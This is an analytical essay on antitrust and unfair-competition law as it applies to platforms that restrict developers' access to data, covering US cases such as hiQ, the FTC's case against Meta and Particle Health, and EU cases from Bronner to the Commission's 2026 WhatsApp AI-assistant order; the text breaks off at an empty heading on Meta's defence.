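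Section 17200 covers the conduct of a single firm, whereas the Cartwright Act, California's main antitrust statute, has traditionally covered only agreements between firms. When Chen first ordered LinkedIn to stop blocking hiQ, he relied partly on Section 17200, finding serious questions about whether LinkedIn was using its power in professional networking to gain an unfair advantage in data analytics. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order for other reasons and did not decide the Section 17200 question.

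The most important win for a developer under Section 17200 was about payments rather than data. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple over its App Store rules. After a trial in 2021, the judge rejected Epic's federal antitrust claims but ruled that Apple had acted unfairly by stopping developers from telling iPhone users about other ways to pay. The Ninth Circuit upheld both conclusions in 2023, holding that Epic's failure to prove parts of its federal case did not make Apple's conduct fair under state law.

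A developer who simply loses access to an API has a harder case. In 2001 a California appeals court held that if antitrust law permits a manufacturer to refuse to supply dealers who ignore its pricing policy, the refusal is not unfair under Section 17200 either. A platform would cite that ruling along with *Trinko*. A private plaintiff who wins under Section 17200 can get an injunction and recover money that the defendant took from it, but not damages for lost business.

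### Emergency orders to restore access

A company that depends on one platform's data may close before trial if it loses access, so the first dispute is often over a temporary order. PeopleBrowsr, an analytics company in San Francisco, paid Twitter more than $1 million a year for the "firehose", a live feed of every public tweet. In 2012 Twitter decided to end the contract, which it could do without giving a reason, and make PeopleBrowsr buy from a reseller instead.

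PeopleBrowsr sued in a California court that November, and its claims included one under Section 17200. A judge ordered Twitter to keep the feed running for the time being. Twitter moved the case to federal court, but Chen sent it back in March 2013 because PeopleBrowsr was relying on state law. The two companies settled the following month. PeopleBrowsr kept the firehose until the end of 2013 and then had to use a reseller. It had gained about a year to adapt, but no court decided whether Twitter had acted unfairly.

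Other developers may have won similar concessions without publicity. Farella Braun + Martel, a law firm that has represented both sides in such cases, says there have been many private disputes but few public lawsuits. Credible threats to sue may therefore be more effective than published rulings suggest.

In 2019 another judge, Phyllis Hamilton, denied an emergency order to Stackla, a marketing company that found customers' posts and photographs for brands to reuse. Facebook had cut off Stackla's access after accusing it of scraping Instagram. Hamilton gave weight to the public's interest in Facebook policing its platforms and protecting users' privacy. Facebook alleged misconduct, whereas Twitter had ended PeopleBrowsr's access for commercial reasons. Stackla also made its request the year after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when Facebook had faced heavy criticism for giving developers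 too much data.

Authenticom won a temporary order giving it access to car dealers' data, but an appeals court overturned it. Dealers keep their sales and service records in software from suppliers such as CDK Global and Reynolds and Reynolds. They gave Authenticom logins, which it used to copy these records and pass them to companies that sold the dealers other services. Authenticom alleged that CDK and Reynolds had agreed in 2015 to shut out such intermediaries. In July 2017 a federal judge in Wisconsin ordered both companies to give Authenticom access while the case continued.

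The appeals court in Chicago vacated that order in November 2017. It reasoned that if the agreements were illegal, a judge could stop the two companies from enforcing them, but could not make the companies do business with Authenticom on terms they had never accepted. So proving the agreements illegal would not have guaranteed Authenticom the access it needed to stay in business.

Plaintiffs had more success obtaining money. Authenticom eventually settled, and in 2024 CDK agreed to pay $630 million to a group of software companies that accused it of conspiring with its competitor Reynolds and overcharging them for access to dealers' data. Courts treat alleged agreements between competitors far more strictly than one company's decision to close its API.

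### Medical records

The most successful recent claim outside social media concerns medical records. Epic Systems, which is unrelated to Epic Games, supplies the software many American hospitals use to keep these records. Particle Health gathers records for its customers through Carequality, a network that lets different record systems exchange data. Particle sued Epic in New York in September 2024. MedCity News' *Judge Advances Particle Health’s Antitrust Lawsuit Against Epic* (2025) reports that Particle accuses Epic of using its influence over Carequality to block access to records and protect its position in payer platforms, which health insurers use to obtain and analyse patients' data.

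On September 5, 2025, Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald let Particle pursue its claims against Epic under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, along with a claim that Epic interfered with its contracts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Epic Systems Will Face Part of Health-Records Antitrust Suit* (2025). She found that Particle had alleged enough to support an inference that Epic's actions were uneconomic, according to MLex's *Epic Systems fails to get Particle's US antitrust claims dismissed* (2025). hiQ's allegations against LinkedIn had not supported such an inference. Buchwald did not decide whether Particle could prove its claims once it had gathered evidence.

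Epic says it acted to protect patients' privacy. Its spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit*) that Buchwald had dismissed most of Particle's claims and called a corrective plan that Carequality imposed on Particle "entirely reasonable". Privacy is a stronger reason for restricting access to medical records than to posts that anyone can read. Particle will have to show that Epic went further than privacy required.

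| Case | Conduct | Theory | Outcome | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X v. Bright Data | Barring users and customers from buying scraped posts | Exclusionary agreements and monopolisation | Most counterclaims survived; settlement in principle in June 2025 | Motion to dismiss |
| hiQ v. LinkedIn | Blocking a scraper of public profiles | Refusal to deal, essential facility and others | Antitrust claims dismissed in 2020 | Motion to dismiss |
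| PeopleBrowsr v. Twitter | Ending a paid data feed | California's unfair-competition law, among others | Access kept until the end of 2013 | Temporary order, then settlement |
| Stackla v. Facebook | Cutting off a marketing company accused of scraping | Request to restore access | Emergency order denied in 2019 | Request for a temporary order |
| Authenticom v. CDK | Blocking a company that used dealers' logins | Agreement between competitors, among others | Access order vacated in 2017; later settlement | Appeal over a preliminary injunction |
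| Particle Health v. Epic Systems | Allegedly blocking access to patients' records | Monopolisation | Section 2 claims survived in September 2025 | Motion to dismiss |

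## Is a platform that holds users' posts a monopolist?

The scrapers and developers who sued platforms never got as far as proving monopoly power. The FTC tried to prove that Meta had it in a six-week trial in 2025, and lost because of how the judge defined the market. A developer suing over access to posts would face the same problem, since a platform that holds all the posts on its own site may have only a small share of a larger market.

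### Markets without prices

American courts usually define a market with the hypothetical monopolist test. They imagine that one firm controls a group of products and ask whether it could profit by raising the price slightly above the competitive level, usually by 5%, and keeping it there. If too many customers would switch to something else, the group is too small, so the court adds the closest substitute and repeats the test. Judge James Boasberg illustrated this with pencils in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. If a firm that made every pencil would lose money on a 5% rise because buyers turned to pens, pencils and pens belong in the same market.

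Courts often define a market by asking whether a monopolist could profitably raise prices by about 5%. Because Facebook and Instagram are free, Judge Boasberg instead asked whether a firm that controlled both apps would profit by making them about 5% worse than they would be under competition, for example by adding advertisements. Nobody can directly observe such a decline in quality, because an app may show more advertisements while improving its other features, and there is no common unit for adding up the changes.

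Boasberg concluded that advertisements bother users little, which makes them a poor substitute for a price. Facebook users who saw no advertisements spent only 7% more time on the app. In Europe, where Meta has to offer versions without advertisements, fewer than one user in 10,000 paid the €5.99 or €7.99 a month. The European figure may also reflect a reluctance to pay anything for a service that has always been free.

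The data that users give up may also count as a price. In a separate lawsuit, Meta's users claim that a monopoly let Facebook obtain their personal data without paying for it, and in June 2026 they asked an appeals court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *Meta Users Press Appeals Court To Reinstate Monopoly Claims* (2026). They argue that the price of a social network would be below zero in a competitive market, because a rival would have paid people to join. That is possible, but a court has few real examples to compare it with.

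The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thinks Boasberg accepted in principle that falling quality can be direct evidence of monopoly, although he rejected the FTC's evidence that quality had fallen. Future plaintiffs can therefore still use the argument if they find a better way to measure quality.

### Users, advertisers and buyers of data

A platform's three groups of customers have different alternatives. A shoe company that finds Reddit's advertising too expensive can buy time on television, but that option doesn't help a research firm that wants to know what people on Reddit say about the shoes.

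| Market | Customers | What they give the platform | Possible alternatives to Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service to users | People who read and write posts | Attention, posts and personal data | Facebook groups, Discord, X |
| Advertising | Companies with something to sell | Payment for advertisements | Google, Meta, television |
| Supply of data | Developers, analysts and AI companies | API fees and licence payments | Posts from other sites, scraped copies, news archives |

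The revenues also differ greatly. In 2024, Reddit earned about $1.2 billion from advertising and about $115 million from everything else, mainly data licences. Meta earned $161 billion from advertising that year.

Lawyers sometimes move between these markets without saying so. Evidence that people spend most of their social networking time on Meta's platforms does not show that Meta controls the supply of posts to AI companies, and a high API price does not show that users have nowhere else to talk. A plaintiff can allege that conduct in one market protects a monopoly in another, but it must still prove the monopoly in the market it names. The FTC made this kind of allegation when it claimed that Facebook's API policies kept rival networks from winning users.

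The Supreme Court has sometimes combined two groups of customers into one market. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), it treated cardholders and shops as a single market because every card payment involves both. The Court said newspapers are different because readers care little about how many advertisements a newspaper carries. A social network seems closer to a newspaper, so courts can usually treat users and advertisers as separate markets.

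### The FTC's market for friends' posts

The FTC defined the market on the users' side of the platform, claiming that Meta monopolised personal social networking, meaning apps that people use to keep up with friends and family. It included Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small network called MeWe. It left out TikTok and YouTube because, in its view, people open them for entertainment. Meta replied that people now open its own apps mainly for entertainment too.

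The evidence on how people use the apps favoured Meta. By January 2025, content from friends made up 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram. They spent most of their Instagram time on Reels, short videos by strangers that an algorithm selects. Meta had copied the format from TikTok. In a test on Instagram, users with Reels spent almost 50% more time on the app than users without it. When Facebook showed people 20% more or fewer posts from friends, the time they spent there barely changed.

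The FTC answered that Meta had entered a second market, much as a town's only supermarket keeps its power over groceries when it starts selling pet food in competition with pet shops. Boasberg rejected the comparison because people had been leaving Facebook and Instagram for TikTok before Meta added Reels to keep them. If users gave up their friends' posts to watch strangers' videos, the two were to some extent substitutes.

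The FTC also tried to prove monopoly power directly, without defining a market. It cited Meta's high profits, but its experts had not ruled out other causes, such as better advertising technology, or compared Meta with other successful technology companies. It also cited falling scores in user surveys, which Boasberg thought mostly reflected news coverage of the company. He found that Meta's apps had improved over the past decade. He acknowledged that more competition might have made them even better, but the FTC had no evidence of how good they would have been.

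### What people did when an app disappeared

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia relied most on an experiment by John List, an economist Meta hired as an expert. He tracked the phones of 6,000 people for four weeks. For the next four weeks, he paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram, while others received a fixed sum. People in the first group cut their use by about two-thirds.

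List then measured where the time went. People who already watch a lot of YouTube will watch more of it whenever they have a free hour, so he divided each app's share of the freed time by its earlier share of people's time. A ratio above 1 means people turned to the app more than would be expected from their habits.

| App | Ratio for people paid to leave Facebook | Ratio for people paid to leave Instagram |
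|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4.0 | n/a |
| Facebook | n/a | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Snapchat came last in both groups, which made it hard for the FTC to include Snapchat in the market while excluding TikTok and YouTube. But the highest ratio was for Instagram among people leaving Facebook, and Meta owns both. A firm that controlled only those two apps would keep many of the users it annoyed on either one, because they would switch to the other.

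Boasberg also considered four occasions when an app became unavailable:

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| YouTube outage of 90 minutes, 2018 | Time on Facebook rose 7% |
| India's ban on TikTok, after nine months | Time on Facebook rose more than 60% and on Instagram 150% |
| Meta outage of several hours, October 2021 | TikTok gained the most time, then YouTube; Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok |
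| TikTok shutdown in the United States for about half a day, January 2025 | Time on Instagram rose 58–72% and on Facebook 10–12% |

List compared India with a weighted average of other countries whose use of the apps had followed the same pattern before the ban. Relative to that average, time on Facebook did not change and time on Instagram rose only about 25%. The ban is better evidence than the outages because it lasted long enough for people to form new habits.

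None of this evidence tests a 5% change. Someone who cannot open Instagram may watch YouTube for the afternoon but still put up with a slightly worse Instagram for years. A payment of $4 an hour is also a large price for a free app. Boasberg conceded that none of the evidence met the formal test and that India is a different market. He relied on it anyway because it was consistent, Meta had spent billions responding to TikTok and YouTube, and the FTC had offered no switching measurements of its own.

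The FTC also objected that a monopolist raises its price until customers start to leave, so switching at today's price does not show that the price is competitive. Lawyers call this mistake the Cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case in which the Supreme Court decided that cellophane competed with other wrapping materials. Boasberg replied that the fallacy could not explain which apps people chose during an outage, and that advertisements affected behaviour too little to distort the results much. He also answered that the fallacy matters only if Meta is already a monopolist. This is less satisfying because defining the market was supposed to help settle that question, though the FTC did have the burden of proof.

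### Meta's share and the date that counts

With TikTok and YouTube in the market, Meta had about 30% of the time people spent, far too little for a monopoly. Boasberg thought the case for including TikTok was overwhelming but found YouTube more debatable, so he also calculated the shares without YouTube. On the FTC's expert's figures, Meta then had 54% of time spent, 59% of monthly users and 62% of daily users. Boasberg held that this was still not enough, particularly since Meta's share of time had fallen from about 58% in 2022.

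He preferred measuring time spent to counting users because most Americans use several of these apps and would be counted more than once. Time spent also determines how many advertisements an app can show. But it gives extra weight to video, since people can look at a friend's photograph in a second and may watch a video for ten minutes.

The FTC had to prove that Meta holds monopoly power now. Judge Boasberg had read Section 13(b) of the FTC Act as covering only current or imminent violations when he dismissed the agency's claims about Facebook's API rules, and he applied the same reading to monopoly power. He accepted that personal social networking may have been a separate market in 2012 and 2014, when Meta bought Instagram and WhatsApp, and even in 2020, when the FTC sued.

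This reading helps a defendant whose market changes during a long case. It matters less to a developer seeking damages for a past loss, because Section 13(b) applies only to the FTC. That developer could try to prove that the platform had monopoly power when it closed the API, but would have to sue within the four-year limit.

### The FTC's appeal

The FTC announced its appeal on January 20, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026) quotes FTC spokesperson Joe Simonson as saying that Meta's market power was "on full display for everyone to see in 2020". The year matters because the agency wants the D.C. Circuit to judge Meta's power as of the date it sued, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

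The FTC says in its opening brief, quoted in MLex's *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta* (2026), that no other court has required it to prove a violation as of the date of the decision. It warns that this requirement would prevent courts from remedying past violations that still cause harm or might happen again. A coalition of 29 attorneys general supports the appeal, according to the Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Ford Files Brief in Meta Antitrust Case* (2026).

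The American Antitrust Institute (2026) argues that Boasberg was bound to define the market too broadly because he used evidence from price rises of between 12% and infinity to answer a question about a 5% rise. It says he should have started with Facebook and Instagram alone and added other apps only if a firm controlling those two could not profit from making them slightly worse. List's high ratio for Instagram gives this argument some support. The institute also thinks Meta's continued profits after TikTok arrived suggest that TikTok does not restrain Meta.

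Opposing the FTC's bid to revive its monopoly case, Meta said in August that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's news feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Meta on August 27, when the court had not yet scheduled oral argument. The FTC was still urging the court to reinstate the case in early October, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

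The Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025) predicted that an appeal would be difficult because appeals courts seldom overturn a trial judge's findings of fact. The FTC's best chance may be its argument that the market should be assessed as of 2020, because the choice of date is a question of law, which appeals judges decide afresh. If they agree, Boasberg's own doubts about the market in that year would help the agency.

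The Congressional Research Service also notes that the FTC could have challenged the purchases under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which does not require monopoly power. A developer cut off from an API cannot use Section 7, because it covers only acquisitions.

### Can one platform's posts be a market?

A developer who wants posts would define the data market as narrowly as possible, as Bright Data did with its market for "public-square data".

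The argument for a narrow market is strongest for live events. When a bank is rumoured to be failing, a trading firm wants to know what people are saying that minute. An archive can't provide that, and another network helps only if the same people are posting there. X would answer that the firm can also follow news wires, Threads and Bluesky, a smaller network that has offered its live feed of public posts for free. A court would want to know how often those sources carry the same information and how long they take to do so.

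AI developers training a general model have many sources besides Reddit, including Wikipedia, books, computer code, news archives and large collections of web pages. They may want Reddit's posts as well, but that does not mean they need them. Google's $60 million agreement shows that the posts are valuable, not that Google had no alternative. The argument that Reddit is a monopolist is stronger for an AI search engine that wants recent opinions on which vacuum cleaner lasts, because encyclopedias and old books do not contain them.

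An app such as Apollo has no substitute for Reddit, because its users want to read and answer posts there and would have no use for posts from X. But almost any specialised business can say the same of its supplier. A repair shop that services only one brand of car, for example, depends on one manufacturer for parts.

American courts sometimes accept a market limited to one company's products. In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), independent repair companies accused Kodak of withholding parts for its photocopiers. The Supreme Court allowed a market in Kodak parts because customers who had already bought an expensive copier could not easily change brands. In *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), the Ninth Circuit required a plaintiff who relies on this kind of lock-in to show that customers did not know about the restriction when they first chose the product, could not easily estimate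 its cost, and would find it expensive to switch.

Developers who built apps on a free API can reasonably argue that their switching costs are high, because years of their work may be useless on another platform. It is harder for them to argue that they didn't know the risk. API terms commonly let the platform change or withdraw access, so the platform would argue that developers accepted that risk. Developers could answer that they had no reason to expect a bill of $20 million a year from such a general warning.

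Developers may also be able to show that the platform charges dependent customers more. The FTC similarly claimed that Meta showed more advertisements to users who especially valued friends' posts, but the evidence contradicted this, and Facebook's new tab for friends' posts had no advertisements. A platform that negotiates separate licences with AI companies, analysts and app developers can much more easily charge each group a different price. If it can raise the price for reading apps alone, those apps may form a market even though AI companies have many alternatives.

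### Working out a 5% rise

Economists have a formula for how many customers a seller can lose before a price rise stops being worthwhile. Suppose a platform sells a feed of posts to 1,000 companies for $100 a month each, and serving each one costs $20. The platform keeps $80 per customer, a margin of 80%, and makes $80,000 a month. If it raises the price to $105, it keeps $85 per customer. It can lose 58 customers and still be slightly better off, but losing 59 leaves it worse off. This limit is the critical loss:

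critical loss = price rise ÷ (price rise + margin) = 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.80) ≈ 5.9%

With a margin of only 20%, the critical loss, which is the share of customers a platform could lose before a price rise became unprofitable, would be 20%. But posts cost little to copy, so almost the whole price is margin, and each lost customer costs the platform nearly a full payment. If even 8% of customers would leave, the price rise would be unprofitable and the market must include something besides that platform's posts, which gives platforms reason to favor this formula.

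Suppose 100 of the 1,000 customers would leave, and 70 of them would buy a similar feed from a second platform that also keeps $80 per customer. The first platform's profit falls to $76,500. A firm that owned both feeds would earn another $5,600 from those 70 customers, for a total of $82,100, more than the original $80,000. The two feeds together then form a market, and the first platform's share of it may be no more than half.

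The same high margin can also be evidence for the developer. A seller with an 80% margin presumably has customers who are not very sensitive to price, since otherwise it would have gained by charging less. In the standard model, a firm whose most profitable price gives it an 80% margin would lose about 6% of its sales if it raised that price by 5%, which is just over the critical loss. Even a complete monopolist would lose money by going above its most profitable price, so starting the test from the current price repeats the Cellophane fallacy.

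A court should start from the competitive price, but nobody knows what that is for posts. If it were $40 in this example, the margin would be 50% and the critical loss would be 9.1%. A price equal to the cost of one more copy would be close to zero and would not cover the cost of running the site. Reddit charged nothing before 2023, so a 5% increase from that price would still be zero.

In a case like Apollo's, the formula counts a developer that closes down as a lost sale, just like one that switches, even though closing suggests that the developer had no substitute. It also ignores any advertising revenue that Reddit gained from Apollo's former users.

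### How large a share is enough?

American courts have no fixed market-share threshold, but they rarely find monopoly power below about 60% or 65%. Judge Learned Hand wrote in the *Alcoa* case of 1945 that 90% is enough, 60% or 64% is doubtful, and 33% is certainly not enough. An appeals court noted in 2014 that the Supreme Court had never found monopoly power in a firm with less than 75%. The American Antitrust Institute argues that any share above 50% should be enough, which would cover Meta in a market that excludes YouTube.

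The EU sets a lower threshold. Its Court of Justice held in *AKZO* (1991) that a market share of 50% is normally evidence of dominance by itself. The European Commission said in 2009 that dominance is unlikely below 40%, although the EU courts had already upheld a finding that British Airways was dominant with a share just under that.

| Share of the market | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
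| Below 40% | Too low | Dominance unlikely |
| 40–50% | Too low in most courts | Possible with other evidence |
| 50–65% | Doubtful | Normally dominant |
| 65–75% | Often enough, with barriers to entry | Normally dominant |
| Above 75% | Usually enough, with barriers to entry | Normally dominant |

The choice of market usually matters more than the threshold. In 2019, Germany's competition authority found that Facebook had more than 95% of the daily users of social networks in Germany, after excluding YouTube, Snapchat and Twitter from the market. In 2025, Meta had about 30% of the United States market as Judge Boasberg defined it. Under any threshold used in Europe or the United States, the first share would suggest monopoly power and the second would not.

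Reddit and X would probably fall below every threshold as services to users or as sellers of advertising, because both are much smaller than Meta, which itself fell short. As suppliers of data, each has a very large share only if the market is limited to its own posts or to a use that few other sources can serve. Even then, companies that sell scraped copies would take part of that market, as long as they can do so lawfully.

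A developer can depend completely on a platform that has no monopoly. A company whose only product helps moderators run Reddit forums would lose its whole business if Reddit cut it off, even if Reddit supplied just 10% of the public posts that developers buy. Courts consider the alternatives open to customers as a group, so one customer's dependence is weak evidence of monopoly unless many others are in the same position. The EU's newer platform law avoids this obstacle because regulators can designate the largest companies for regulation without proving dominance.

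## Does EU competition law reach further?

Under EU law, even a dominant company may usually refuse to supply a competitor. The EU's Court of Justice first adopted a rule that protected such refusals almost as strongly as *Trinko* does, but it has since limited that rule to certain kinds of infrastructure. In June 2026 the European Commission relied on the narrower version when it ordered Meta to give rival AI assistants free access to a WhatsApp API.

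### Home delivery in Austria

In the mid-1990s Oscar Bronner published *Der Standard*, a daily newspaper with less than 4% of Austria's circulation. His competitor Mediaprint had almost half and ran the only nationwide network for delivering newspapers to homes in the early morning. Bronner offered to pay for delivery, but Mediaprint refused. He argued that the post arrived too late in the day and that he had too few subscribers to support his own network.

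In *Bronner* (1998), the Court of Justice held that the refusal would be an abuse of dominance only if:

1. it was likely to eliminate all competition from Bronner in the market for daily newspapers;
2. Mediaprint could not objectively justify it; and
3. home delivery was indispensable to his business, meaning that no actual or potential substitute existed.

Bronner could not show that access to Mediaprint's home-delivery network was indispensable, because readers could also buy *Der Standard* in shops and at kiosks or receive it by post. He also could not rely on his paper's small circulation, because he would have had to show that a second delivery network could not cover its costs even for a publisher with a circulation comparable to Mediaprint's.

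A developer who wants a platform's public posts could fail for the same reasons. The platform would argue that scraping is a substitute and that a developer's lack of money does not make the API indispensable. The developer could reply that the platform forbids scraping. That reply may be stronger in Europe than in California, because the Court of Justice held in *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015) that a website's terms can restrict copying of data that neither copyright nor database law protects.

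### Listings, sales zones and server protocols

The Court adds conditions when the input is intellectual property. Magill, an Irish publisher, wanted to print a weekly guide to all the television channels available in Ireland. Each broadcaster published a guide to its own programmes and used its copyright in the listings to stop Magill. In 1995 the Court upheld a Commission order requiring the broadcasters to license the listings. They were the only source of the information, viewers wanted a combined guide that nobody sold, and the broadcasters had no justification for a refusal that reserved the whole market for weekly guides to themselves.

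*IMS Health* (2004) concerned a map that divided Germany into 1,860 zones, which IMS used to arrange the pharmacy sales figures it sold to drug companies. A competitor found that customers did not want figures arranged any other way. The Court held that a company seeking a licence must intend to offer something new for which there is potential demand, not just duplicate what the owner already sells. It also told the German court to consider how far the drug companies had helped to design the zones.

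The drug companies' contribution mattered because it might have made them too dependent on the zones to buy from anyone else, but it did not give them or the competitor a right to share in the map. Users' authorship of a platform's posts would presumably count in the same limited way, as evidence that a rival cannot recreate the archive.

The EU's Microsoft case loosened the conditions. Microsoft had withheld information that competing server software needed to work smoothly with Windows computers in an office. The Commission fined it €497 million in 2004 and ordered it to disclose the information, and the EU's lower court upheld the decision in 2007. The court did not require proof that the refusal blocked a particular new product. It was enough that the refusal limited technical development in a way that harmed consumers and threatened to eliminate effective competition, even if a few small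 competitors survived. Novell lost its US lawsuit over withdrawn Windows APIs because Microsoft had not sacrificed any profit, but EU law does not require such a sacrifice.

Platforms seldom own the copyright in users' posts, so these cases fit user-generated data imperfectly. But EU law gives a company rights in a database if it has invested substantially in collecting, checking or presenting the contents. A platform could rely on those rights to argue that a request for bulk data is a request for a licence.

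### When the platform offers a bad price

In 2023 Reddit set a price for supplying Apollo rather than refusing to supply it. Under *linkLine*, an American company with no duty to deal may set a price that leaves a competitor no margin. The Court of Justice reached the opposite result in *TeliaSonera* (2011), a case about a Swedish phone company that sold broadband connections to its competitors. It held that a dominant firm can abuse its position by squeezing competitors between its wholesale and retail prices, even if the wholesale product is not indispensable to them. Courts usually ask whether the firm's own retail business could survive if it had to pay the wholesale price.

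Reddit's own app might not have passed that test. Apollo would have owed about $30 a year for an average user, while Reddit earned about $12 per daily user from advertising in 2024, based on revenue of about $1.2 billion and roughly 100 million daily users at the end of the year. The comparison is rough because Apollo's users were probably more active than most and Americans bring in more advertising revenue. Apollo would also have had to prove that Reddit was dominant.

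*TeliaSonera* is one of several judgments that have reduced *Bronner*'s reach, as Schrepel (2026) explains in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*. Another concerned a Lithuanian railway that tore up a stretch of track. According to Network Law Review's *Competition Stories*, the Court said in that case that *Bronner* was meant to protect infrastructure that the dominant firm owns and has developed for its own business with its own investment. That description left open what happens when a firm builds something for other companies to use.

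### Android Auto

Android Auto is Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's built-in screen. In 2018 the energy company Enel launched JuicePass in Italy, an app for finding and reserving charging stations for electric cars, and asked Google to make it work with Android Auto. Google refused. It had templates that let outside developers adapt media and messaging apps, but none for charging apps. It later cited security and the need to ration its engineers' time. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million, and an Italian court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how EU law applied (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23*, 2025).

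Google relied mainly on *Bronner*. It argued that JuicePass hardly needed Android Auto, because drivers were increasingly using JuicePass without it and competing apps were also managing without it (Van Bael & Bellis, 2025).

On February 25, 2025, the Court of Justice held that Enel did not have to show indispensability. It is enough that a dominant firm developed a platform intending third parties to use it, and that access would make the third party's app more attractive to consumers. According to Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025), the Court reasoned that forcing a firm to open a network built for private use interferes with property and freedom of contract and reduces the incentive to invest. A firm that intended others to use its platform from the start loses much less by admitting another user.

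A refusal must still be capable of harming competition. The growth of JuicePass and its competitors did not rule out such harm, because they might have grown more with access to Android Auto. Google could justify its refusal if a template would have compromised Android Auto's security or integrity, or if writing one was technically impossible. Otherwise it had to write one within a reasonable time, and it could ask for appropriate payment.

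American law would not have helped Enel, which had no earlier dealings with Android Auto. Judge Boasberg rejected the claim about Vine because there were no earlier dealings in that case either. Under the European ruling, the access Google gave other developers counted against Google.

The line between a private network and a shared platform is less clear than the Court made it sound. Mediaprint delivered one newspaper it did not publish, the *Wirtschaftsblatt*, which also paid it for printing and distribution. One outside customer evidently does not turn a delivery network into a platform, but the Court has not explained how many would. In *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms*, Vandenborre, Frese and colleagues (2025) warn companies that a dominant firm that opens an asset and later hinders particular users is probably breaking the law.

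### WhatsApp opens its API, then bans AI assistants

Meta's WhatsApp for Business API lets companies exchange messages with WhatsApp users, such as an airline answering a passenger's question about a delayed flight. Meta opened it to businesses of all sizes in May 2022, and companies then began using it to offer general-purpose AI assistants. Drawing on the Commission's decision, Schrepel dates the arrival of Luzia to April 2023, Microsoft's Copilot to autumn 2024, ChatGPT to December 2024 and Perplexity to April 2025. From November 2024, Meta did not charge for these assistants' replies.

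On October 15, 2025, Meta changed its terms to bar general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp's API. The ban applied to newcomers immediately and to existing providers from January 15, 2026. Meta kept its own assistant, Meta AI, in WhatsApp. According to Baltimore Star's *Meta told to give competing AI chatbots WhatsApp access*, the complaints came from the French startup Agentik, a Spanish company and The Interaction Company, the Californian developer of an assistant called Poke.

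The Commission opened an investigation on December 4, 2025. In February 2026 it sent Meta a formal statement of its preliminary case for a temporary order. On March 4 Meta let the assistants back in but, according to Schrepel, began charging them €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the recipient's country. In April the Commission objected to the fee too. Meta then offered a month of free access from May 13 while the two sides discussed a settlement.

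On June 9, 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to readmit third-party AI assistants to WhatsApp within five working days, free of charge, on the terms that had applied before October 15, 2025. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties.

### Why the Commission treated the fee as a ban

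Suppose an assistant sends 100 million replies a month on WhatsApp. Before the ban, they cost it nothing.

| | At the lowest rate | At the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per message | €0.0490 | €0.1323 |
| 100 million messages a month | €4.9 million | €13.23 million |
| One user who gets 10 replies a day, per month | €14.70 | €39.69 |

A hundred million replies would serve only about 333,000 people for a month at ten replies a day. Most providers offer a free version of their assistant and sell subscriptions to a minority of users, so few providers could recover €14.70 a month from each person who writes to their assistant on WhatsApp. They would also have to pay for the computing needed to generate each reply.

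The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera (2026), called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*. In the decision, the Commission treated the fee as equivalent to refusing access. If the Commission had looked only at whether Meta formally offered access, any dominant company could have replaced an unlawful ban with a price nobody would pay. Charging Meta AI the same fee would not have put it on equal terms with competitors, because Meta would have been paying itself.

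However, the equivalence depends on the customer. Five cents may be trivial for a travel agent that answers one question and sells a €900 holiday. The Commission also did not decide what fee would be lawful.

Reddit's fees for an average user would likewise have exceeded the price of Apollo's most expensive subscription. Under the Commission's reasoning, if Reddit had been dominant, it could not have defended those fees by arguing that it had not banned anyone.

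### A new test for a platform that was once open

In its WhatsApp decision, the Commission followed *Android Auto* rather than *Bronner*. It asked whether Meta had departed from competition on the merits, meaning competition through better products or lower prices, and whether its conduct could exclude rivals. It accepted that access "does not need to be indispensable". Schrepel examined 676 Commission decisions and found that only the WhatsApp decision cited *Android Auto*.

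He also found that the Commission had used Meta's earlier openness in a new way in the WhatsApp case, as the reason for setting aside the rules on refusals. In older cases, a dominant firm that cut off an existing customer could still rely on those rules, and the history of supply was one fact to weigh under them. In a case about spare parts for watches, the Commission thought that history insufficient by itself. The Commission nonetheless described Meta's October ban as an outright refusal of access, which makes it awkward to say that the law on refusals is irrelevant.

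The Commission went further than the Court on investment. It reasoned that Meta had already decided to invest in a platform for others and to give them access, so Meta could not now argue that a duty to give access would discourage investment. That reasoning is persuasive about money Meta has already spent, but it overlooks companies that are now deciding whether to open an API, knowing they may be unable to close it later. In *Novell*, Neil Gorsuch raised the same concern about the American rule, although he required much more than an earlier relationship before imposing a duty.

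### Meta's defence and its appeal

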